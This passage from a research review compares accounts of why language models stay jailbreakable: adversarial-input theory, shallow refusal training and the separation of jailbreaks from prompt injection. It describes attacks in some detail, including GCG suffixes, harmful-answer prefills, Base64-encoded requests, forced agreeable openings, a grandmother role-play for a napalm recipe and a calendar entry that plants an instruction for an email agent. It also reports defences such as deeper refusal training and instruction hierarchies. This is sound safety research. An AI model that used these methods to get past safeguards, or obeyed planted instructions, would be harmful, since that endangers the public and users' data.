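| Added sentences | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
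| 15 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.999 |

Suppose further safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller. The attacker needs only about ten more sentences to reach the same point, because the prompt length needed depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were zero, no number of doublings would raise it. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it cannot protect against adversarial prompts.

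The result extends to some common safeguards. If the operator puts an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates $n$ replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker's prompt grows by $\log n / \beta$ sentences, or about ten in this example for $n = 1{,}000$. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

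The proof applies to any behaviour that one can score sentence by sentence, not just refusals, so it supports the view that a jailbreak is one case of a general attack.

### Do trained models meet the conditions?

Wolf and colleagues point out that treating a model as a mixture requires few assumptions. A model learns from many sources of text, so its output can be described as a weighted sum over those sources, sorted into a better-behaved and a worse-behaved group. The theorem's other conditions are much stronger. Suppose a model writes a rude sentence 1% of the time regardless of what came before. It would write ten in a row with a probability of only $10^{-20}$, and longer runs would be rarer still, so no component with a fixed weight could account for them. A prompt full of rude sentences would not make this model more likely to write another. The theorem therefore depends on a model's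 tendency to continue in the style of the text it has read. Language models have that tendency, but experiments are needed to show how strongly it survives safety training.

The researchers could not extract the components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and gave the original model text written by the copy. The original began to lose its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20 across settings, so each sentence would multiply the odds by at least 150 rather than by 2.

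These experiments support the proposed mechanism more than the exact theorem. The unmodified chat model served as the well-behaved component in one experiment and as the whole mixture in another, but strictly it cannot be both. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not answers to dangerous requests. The prompts were ordinary sentences, whereas GCG often produces gibberish. The formula allows gibberish, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, but the experiments don't show that GCG's suffixes work by raising that ratio.

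Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. If so, safety training itself adds to the weakness, which does not follow from the general view.

Later work gives a reason to think that training does not remove bad behaviour completely. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) note that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Any harmful answer the earlier model could give therefore remains possible, even if its probability falls close to zero.

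Su and colleagues build on this in their own lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak. Their theory splits a prompt into a concept, such as a bomb, and a query that asks for something about it, and lets the attacker change only the query. It treats whole passages of text as the units of output and counts a jailbreak as successful when the total probability of harmful passages exceeds a small threshold. The bound rises with the attacker's strength and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. Much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions, however, because they assume that an attacker can move the model's output a certain distance towards harmful answers and don't derive that distance from how a model works.

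They call jailbreaks unavoidable, but they found that training can still make them less common. They changed the penalty to pull the model's answers to harmful requests towards those it would give to a safer version of the prompt. Across 11 kinds of test on the HarmBench set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42% with standard training to 37%.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

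Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, use control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. For a fixed text $x_0$, they define the reachable set as every output someone can get by adding at most $k$ tokens. They focus on tokens placed before $x_0$, as in an attack prefix, and assume that the model always picks the most likely next token.

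Their theorem sets a limit on what added text can do. It covers one self-attention layer, the part of a model in which the vector for each token takes in information from other tokens. The layer's output at each position combines a contribution from the fixed text with one from the added tokens. To produce an exact target output, the added tokens have to cancel whatever part of the fixed text's contribution points away from the target. Since each token can contribute only so much, the target is out of reach if, at any position $i$,

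$$\lVert Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the part that needs cancelling, calculated from the output the fixed text would produce alone. On the right, $\gamma_i$ is an upper limit on the effect of one added token. It depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token vectors, and is unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' $\gamma$. If the left side is 6 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5, reaching the target takes at least 12 added tokens, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that 12 or more will be enough. We can also conclude little from it about a complete model, which has many such layers with other calculations between them.

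Bhargava and colleagues ran their experiments on three complete models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are all base models without refusal training. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for text to add that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They used a simple search of their own for up to three added tokens and GCG for four to ten. With up to ten added tokens, they could get the correct next token more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model had originally ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time.

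These high rates are partly due to easy targets, since the model often already ranks the correct next token highly. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the search succeeded in 46% of cases on Falcon-7b. That figure is a minimum, because a better search might have succeeded more often. The search still made some of the least likely tokens the most likely by adding four or fewer tokens, and a token's original rank hardly predicted how many the search needed. Even in a model without refusal training, then, a very low probability is weak protection against optimised text.

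### From one token to a harmful answer

Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work, and their results for single tokens cannot carry over to every longer output. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536 times as many outputs of eleven tokens as there are prefixes of ten. If the software always picks the most likely token, each prefix produces only one output for a given input text. Ten-token prefixes can therefore reach at most one in 65,536 of the possible eleven-token outputs. This fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that longer number sequences needed longer attack texts. A jailbreak avoids much of this difficulty because its search only has to force a target opening, and the model supplies the rest.

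Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study complete outputs. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are almost always surjective, in the sense that the exceptions take up zero volume among all possible settings of the weights. Each block of a transformer adds a correction $f$ to its input $x$, and it calculates this correction from a normalised copy of the input. The correction therefore has a maximum size, however large $x$ is. To produce an output $y$, the block needs an input for which

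$$x = y - f(\mathrm{norm}(x))$$

Since the right side stays within a fixed distance of $y$, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an $x$ exists. The proof does not depend on how developers trained the model, so it holds for any safety training that leaves this structure in place. The researchers demonstrated this by finding input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article written years after its training.

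This may be the broadest support for the general view, but Jiang and Haghtalab say it does not directly apply to chatbots. They assume that an attacker can choose any input vectors, whereas a user can enter only those that correspond to tokens. They also read the outputs at all positions at once, whereas a chatbot writes one token at a time and takes each as input for the next. For that kind of generation, they prove that some outputs are impossible with as few as two steps.

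A surjective system can also be harmless. A program that repeats whatever the user types can produce every possible text, but the user learns nothing new from it. The risk is greater for a robot, because an attacker may already know which movement would cause damage and only needs to make the robot do it.

### Finding an attack that exists

Carlini and colleagues found evidence that earlier search methods missed working inputs by testing them on problems with known solutions. To build these problems, they gave GPT-2 passages that almost always led to the same next token, then tried up to a million short strings in front of each until one produced a rare alternative. The better of the two search methods solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

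GCG has since narrowed the gap between the attacks that exist and those a search can find, but the theorems don't show how much further it can narrow. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that finding a suitable input may be impractical in the worst case, but argue that this offers little safety because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful requests and may have a lot of computing power. Wolf and colleagues answer a similar objection by citing their experiments, in which a fine-tuned copy of the model generated prompts that worked. That method is of limited use to an attacker, since someone who can train a copy to behave badly can usually just use that copy. The method would be more useful if the prompts also worked on a model whose weights the attacker did not have.

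### Small changes that undo a refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, apply this kind of theory to refusals. Ideally, a model's refusals would depend only on how harmful it rates the request. The researchers look at small changes to the input vectors and find the direction that most affects the choice between answering and refusing. They then remove the part of that direction that would change how the model interprets the harmful request. They call any remainder a refusal-escape direction.

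Suppose a toy model has two input dimensions. The direction with the greatest effect on refusal is (3, 4), and the harmful meaning depends only on the first dimension. To keep that meaning fixed, an attacker removes the first component, which leaves (0, 4), and can still weaken the refusal by changing only the second dimension. Many such small steps can turn a refusal into an answer while the model still represents the meaning of the request.

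Chen and colleagues prove that this remainder is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some disappear only under exact mathematical conditions. These include the contributions from normalisation and from a mismatch at the end of the network between what the model treats as harmful and what makes it refuse. The attention layers and other trainable layers would have to cancel these contributions and still handle harmless requests well. The researchers conclude that, under their assumptions, removing every escape direction involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

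Like the surjectivity proof, this theory allows continuous changes to the input that a user who types words cannot make. The definition of an escape direction would also apply to behaviours other than refusal, which fits the general view. But in the successful jailbreaks in the study, the shift from refusing to answering mostly followed the contribution from the mismatch at the end of the network. A different way of training refusals might reduce that mismatch, so the finding is also compatible with a weakness specific to refusal training.

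### Systems that block or end a conversation

Most of these results concern a model that must reply to every prompt. A company can add other safeguards around it, such as a limit on prompt length. In the worked example, a limit of five sentences would keep the weight of the ill-behaved component at 3%. Wolf and colleagues mention such limits as a possible safeguard in theory, but a limit below the three or so sentences in their experiment would make a chatbot almost useless. Ending a conversation after a refusal stops an attacker from adding text over many turns, although the attacker can start again.

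If a filter replaces every flagged reply with a fixed message, no prompt can get a flagged reply to the user, so the complete system is not surjective even if the model is. Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough on its own. With a filter in place, safety also depends on which harmful replies the filter misses.

A jailbreak filter will probably miss some attacks. In *Jailbreak Paradox*, a work in progress, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argue that a perfect jailbreak classifier is impossible and that a weaker model cannot consistently tell whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. People who see jailbreaks as one case of a general attack can add that many filters are neural networks and so have adversarial inputs of their own.

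An imperfect filter can still make attacks much harder, because the attacker has to get past both the model and the filter with the same text, often without access to the filter's weights. Suppose each text that jailbreaks a model has an independent 1% chance of also getting past its filter, and the service closes an account after ten blocked attempts. Any one of these texts would be enough without the filter, but with it the attacker has about a 10% chance of success per account.

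## The view that jailbreaks exploit a weakness peculiar to refusal training

On the general view, a refusal is one kind of output among many. People who hold the opposing view think refusals are different, because a model that declines a harmful request can usually still answer it. Developers train the ability first and the refusal afterwards, on a much narrower range of text. On this view, refusal is a thin addition to the model, and a jailbreak only has to stop it from starting for the model to answer with the abilities it already has.

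### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for the failures of safety training, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two against the third. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be an odd way to continue. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting, and 3% with no attack. Another attack, which banned the usual wording of refusals, succeeded on 25% of requests, but on none when the researchers reversed those rules.

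The second cause is mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Because greater ability created this weakness, the researchers do not expect larger models alone to solve the problem. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

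Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused harmful requests under role-play attacks, which Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist, but a combination of other techniques succeeded on 81% of requests. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two causes, and tests the second by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

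Wei and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial inputs that cause a model to make errors, because a jailbreak brings out an ability the model already has. This distinction supports a special explanation for jailbreaks, but neither of the two causes is unique to refusals. An operator's instruction to keep a system prompt secret competes with a user's instruction to reveal it, and training to protect the prompt may also fail on unfamiliar text. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers wrote most of the attacks by hand and could not look inside the models.

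### Measuring how deep a refusal goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the idea of a thin addition a form that they could measure. They call safety training shallow if it changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. To test for this, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed each answer, token by token, to a safety-trained model and to the base model behind it, and compared what the two predicted next. The measure at position $k$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

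$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer. At the start of the reply, the refusal token has probability 0.1 under the base model and 0.99 under the safety-trained model, so the divergence is 2.22. Some way into a harmful answer, those probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.06. The divergence is then only 0.001, and safety training has made almost no difference at that point.

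In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Their refusals also began in very uniform ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

A further experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests why training might stop there. When they began each of the base models' replies with a few words of refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the words, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma-7B. The base models were already able to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making them start one.

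The usual training methods do little to extend the change further into the reply. Making the first token of a harmful answer very unlikely makes the whole answer very unlikely, even if the model would be certain to write the rest after that token. Human annotators rarely write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once these nearly always start with a refusal, the model hardly ever reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it there.

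*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a gradient-based explanation. When a model learns to predict a token to which it gives probability $p$, the direct gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.9 if the first word of a refusal has probability 0.1, but only 0.01 if a later word already has probability 0.99 because it follows naturally from the words before it. The paper proves that if later tokens are nearly certain, training leaves the model's predictions for them close to those of the base model. In two Llama base models, however, the average probability of later tokens rose only to around 0.5, so the gradient on them shrinks but does not disappear.

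Fine-tuning provides evidence that is more causal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most for the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training method that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and left the later ones much freer. After full fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the ordinary method and 4.6% with the constrained one, so protecting the first few tokens preserved most of its refusals.

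These results concern refusals, which are only part of what people mean by safety. Other researchers have traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal activity, called a refusal direction. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that such findings do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

### What prefills can and cannot do

Qi and colleagues also tested their account with prefills, starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first part of a harmful answer. Five tokens led to a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, ten tokens 51.5%, and 40 tokens 57.0%. Most of the effect therefore came from the first few tokens, as their account predicts.

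Struppek and colleagues' tests on 50 newer models show that the weakness persists, and that larger models in the same family are generally no more resistant. The content of the prefill also matters. Across six recent models, a general offer to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the request on 47.1%, and a prefill that imitated an internal system message on 73.7%. This suggests that the first few tokens alone don't decide the outcome, since any agreement should then have worked about equally well. Some of these models can evidently still refuse after an agreeable start.

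Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before the final answer, have another chance to refuse. When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model gave a harmful reply to only 25% of requests, even counting the best of all their prefills. When the attack skipped the reasoning, the figure was at least 99%. Several other models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then declined in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning.

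Prefills can also succeed where a search for attack text does badly. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three simple prefills on each of 100 requests. At least one prefill worked for 22% of requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. On one of the models this was 82 percentage points better than their own run of GCG, although the prefills had three tries per request. They also used GCG to find text for the start of the reply instead of the user's message. On Llama-3.1-8B, one such text used for all requests did up to 64 points better than a GCG text in the user's message. Part of that gain came from a different choice of target opening rather than from the position.

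### Why an opening is enough

The shallow account also explains why a jailbreak search can aim at a few words. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, point out that the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete replies that start with it:

$$p(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{continuations}} p(\text{opening} + \text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt})$$

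An attacker who makes an opening more probable raises the combined probability of the huge number of possible replies that begin with it, without having to choose one. Suppose an attack gives an opening a probability of 0.6, and the model continues from it with a useful answer half the time. The attack then succeeds 30% of the time, even though any particular 300-word answer might have a probability of almost zero.

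This shortcut works only if the model will produce the rest of the output once it has started. In an arbitrary series of numbers, the first three don't make the fourth more likely, so the search has to make every number likely. The same is true of a command that an agent must issue exactly.

Some attacks that have no refusal to overcome can also use the shortcut of forcing only the opening of a reply. When Geiping and colleagues targeted a repeated greeting, the reply continued for thousands of tokens beyond the target, and when they targeted false facts, the model invented more details. An opening is enough when the attacker will accept any natural continuation of it. Attacks on refusals meet this condition especially well, because safety training has left the model able to write the answer.

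### Choosing a better opening

The standard target opening, which agrees and restates the request, is a poor choice for newer models. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with it 800 times against four open models and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely did and instead gave incomplete replies or dodged the request, for example by turning it into a joke. Lowering the loss reduced outright refusals but hardly changed the overall failure rate. Even prefilling the standard opening often led to empty or evasive replies.

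The researchers therefore chose target openings for each model and request. They had models without safeguards write candidates, and preferred those that the target model was already fairly likely to produce and that usually led to a full answer when used as a prefill. They did not change GCG. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new openings raised the success rate from 14.1% to 79.5% when GCG wrote the entire prompt. When it wrote only a suffix, the rate rose from 12.8% to 54.6% with a 20-token suffix and from 16.4% to 69.7% with a 40-token one. With the entire prompt, the rate rose from 7.4% to 51.2% on Gemma-2, but only from 47.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3.1.

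The same automated judge helped select the openings and score the final replies, which could favour the new method. Scores also improved under three other judges, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Zhu and colleagues infer that developers may have trained the newer models to avoid the familiar openings, or to correct themselves after using one, and that this training does not carry over to new openings. In 2024 they wrote that the result suggested difficulty generalising, while the conference version of *AdvPrefix* (2025) states outright that current safety alignment "fails to generalize to new prefixes". They did not have the models' training data, so they inferred this from the models' behaviour. Another part of the explanation is that some openings are more natural for a given model. Replacing only the first words of the standard opening with ones that Llama-3 uses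 more often lowered the loss and raised the success rate.

The types of failure help to separate these explanations. With the standard opening, 16.2% of the whole-prompt attacks on Llama-3 ended in outright refusal and 69.7% produced incomplete or evasive replies. The new openings cut these shares to 0.3% and 20.1%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the drop in incomplete or evasive replies. A purely shallow safeguard would have failed as soon as the reply began in agreement. Llama-3's safeguard apparently kept working after that point, but much less reliably when the opening was unfamiliar. This is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, occurring in the reply instead of the prompt.

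An attack can also work without targeting a fixed opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced that target with an objective that accounts for the meaning of the model's likely replies. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Published success rates for the standard opening may therefore understate how vulnerable a model is, and a defence that only makes one opening harder to reach may look stronger than it is.

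### Training a model to turn back

If shallow refusals cause jailbreaks, deeper ones should prevent them. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, left out the harmful start half the time, and mixed in ordinary tasks to preserve the model's usefulness. After this training, the model's predictions differed from the base model's much further into a harmful answer than before. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

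| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In the last two rows, the attacker only changes how the software picks tokens, without any attack text, and tries repeatedly until a reply happens to avoid the usual refusal. Training the model to turn back also made these chance replies much less useful to the attacker.

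Lyu and colleagues found a gap in this kind of training. They let a reply begin as a refusal, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point, and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat with further ordinary refusal training gave harmful replies in 77–86% of cases, depending on the length of the insertion. Training the model to recover from harmful starts reduced this to 18–34%. They then trained a model on insertions throughout the reply, choosing at each step the position from which it was most likely to continue the harmful answer. This reduced the rate to 3–6%, with about the same resistance to ordinary prefills as the earlier method. Making a refusal last longer evidently does not ensure that a model can return to refusing at any point.

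*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens and found that earlier training for deeper refusals protected models only against the shorter ones. It proposes reinserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the reply, which often makes the model stop and refuse. A version that reads the model's internal activity at those markers kept the refusal rate near 100% at every length tested. The model therefore still carries a usable signal that the content is harmful, even far into a harmful answer, but normally continues anyway. This is some of the best evidence that the weakness lies in how training connects that signal to a refusal.

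Other training methods have had mixed results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared models trained in stages with models given standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Over the first 128 tokens, the models trained in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and the difference was still large between tokens 20 and 100. They also resisted prefills better. But the training described in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) only reduced the success rate of prefills on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 47.4% to 44.5%.

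A different approach puts a safety decision at the start of the reply, because the start has a strong influence on what follows. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to assess what the user wants, write down whether it will comply, and only then reply. The simpler of its two training methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe replies to attacks spread over several messages from 59.9% to 90.4%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. The method suits open-weight models less well, because an attacker who can write a prefill could write the decision too.

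### Deeper refusals against optimised text

Qi and colleagues found that recovery training prevented more than 90% of the prefill attacks that had previously worked. It prevented 71% of the previously successful GCG attacks on one set of requests and only half on the other. The shallow account therefore explains a substantial part of GCG's success, but GCG remained more effective than prefills after the training.

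One possible reason is that the recovery examples contained ordinary requests, so the model may not have learned to recover from a harmful start when the prompt ends in a strange string of tokens. Another is that GCG's text may weaken refusals later in the reply, even though the search targets only the opening. The first explanation suggests training on a wider range of prompts. The second is closer to the general view that the search can find inputs that work against any behaviour. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

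Lyu and colleagues report a larger improvement. After their training, GCG's success rate on 200 requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the rates for three other automated attacks, which had started at 7.5% or lower, fell to 1% or less. In these tests they compare the new model only with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so some of the improvement could come from additional refusal training of any kind rather than from practice at recovering in the middle of a reply.

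Neither study's main tests combine deeper refusals with target openings chosen for the retrained model. This is a serious omission, because in *AdvPrefix* a model that resisted GCG with the standard opening in almost nine cases out of ten became easy to attack with a different opening. A fairer test would choose new openings after the training and also try an objective based on the whole reply. The low figures show good resistance to the existing attacks, but an attacker who adapts may do considerably better.

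### Openings where there is nothing to refuse

Language models tend to continue a reply as they began it even before refusal training, so the tendency does not come from that training. Qi and colleagues found that starting base models' replies with a few words of refusal eliminated most of their harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues found that in base models, each next token became much more likely after the first few tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer. Refusal training relies on this tendency, and an attacker can then use the same tendency against it.

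Struppek and colleagues also tried their prefills on mathematics and science questions, which the models had no reason to refuse. Scores might have risen if an agreeable start made a model generally more capable or more compliant. On two Qwen3-Next models, most prefills left the mathematics scores almost unchanged and a few raised them slightly. On GPT-OSS-120B, prefills that skipped the reasoning lowered the mathematics score from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill that included a short imitation of the model's reasoning lowered the score by only 4.8 points and still succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests.

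An agreeable opening thus greatly increases harmful answers and has little effect on harmless ones, as one would expect if it mainly removes refusals. The comparison is limited, because the model had little room to improve in mathematics and the prefills did not push it towards a wrong answer. A closer parallel to a jailbreak would be a reply that begins with a false statement or with the first words of a secret system prompt. If models continued those as readily as they continue harmful answers, prefills would be exploiting a weakness in every behaviour that depends on how a reply starts, of which refusal is only the most familiar example.

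## The view that the attacker's goal makes these separate problems

Supporters of the general view and the refusal view look for the cause of a jailbreak inside the model. Supporters of a third view start with the people involved. They accept that one search method can serve many goals, but they don't think that makes the attacks one problem, because two attacks found by the same search may have different attackers and victims and may need different remedies.

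### Who attacks whom

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a napalm recipe, framed as a bedtime story their late grandmother used to tell. The user wrote the whole prompt and wants the answer. The attack works against the developer, who trained the model to refuse. The victim is harder to identify, as *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out, because any harm comes later and falls on people outside the conversation.

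By contrast, the attack works against the user in an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The user asks an assistant who else is invited to a networking event. The assistant opens the calendar entry, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email a friendly greeting to a certain address, and sends the email.

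A friendly greeting is harmless, and the assistant should have sent the same email to the same address if the user had asked. The email is wrong only because of who asked for it, so a model trained to refuse based on content has no reason to refuse it. But a model should refuse a request for dangerous instructions whoever asks. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or extra caution.

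Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 instructions to send ordinary emails, 990 from its user and 10 from attackers. A rule based only on the requested action must either block all 1,000 or allow them all. Planted instructions often look suspicious, for example because they ask for passwords, so checking content helps somewhat. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model which resists data theft by looking for dangerous uploads must also distrust its user's uploads. The model's judgement of what to allow then replaces the user's authority.

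Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of one machine learning problem, but they also distinguish them by the harm they cause. In their account, jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections harm specific users by exposing their data or acting without their permission. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about how to test a defence and the second is about what the defence has to protect.

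### Willison's argument for two terms

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command because the program joined that text to its own code. In a March 2024 post, collected in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), he says an attack is a prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. For instance, a translation app might put its instruction to translate in front of whatever the user types. A user who types a request for a pirate poem may then get the poem, which models are not trained to refuse.

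In that example the attacker is the user, so Willison's test does not always separate the two attacks by who carries them out. Security researchers call this direct injection. Work on agents mostly concerns indirect injection, where the text arrives in material the model reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard set of assumptions in which web pages, emails and tool results are untrusted but the user's input, which is the source of the attack in a jailbreak, is trusted.

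Willison keeps the terms apart mainly for practical reasons. A company that buys a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may block the grandmother story but let through an email that asks the assistant to forward sales figures. People who dislike safety filters may also dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue, although they too would want an assistant that doesn't send their password resets to a stranger.

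Willison also argues in the post that injection is far more serious than jailbreaking. He wrote that the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no crime that had depended on a jailbreak. That was in early 2024, and jailbreaks become more serious as models can help people do more. The risk from injection has grown as well. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite an attack that could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections.

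Researchers still define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in conflicting ways. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats the attacker's objective as the critical difference, while *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows jailbreaking to be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis explain that the categories are based on different criteria, since a jailbreak is defined by its goal and an injection by how it works. Making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor is only an injection. The grandmother story, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

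### Ranking instructions by their source

If what matters is who asked, a model needs a rule about whom to obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes one. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's text can do anything the owner's can. The paper ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs such as web pages.

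A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing the web as one to ignore.

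Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, write the rule as a formula. Let $A_0$ be all possible replies and $S_i$ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the highest-ranked role. The replies still allowed after role $i$ are

$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{or just } A_{i-1} \text{ when that overlap is empty.}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user demands it, no reply satisfies both, so the model drops the user's instruction.

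With no system message, nothing ranks above the request for napalm, so the formula keeps the dangerous answer. It produces a refusal only if a safety rule ranks above the user, either in the system message or as a standing rule from training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues note that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction.

The planted email also gets through if one reads the formula literally, because the assistant can both answer the question about the guests and send the greeting, so the two instructions don't conflict. To stop it, a developer must add a rule that material from tools has no authority. The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise include this rule and place safety training in a tier above every message. A complete policy therefore has a rule about content at the top and a rule about sources below it, which fits the view that these are two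 problems.

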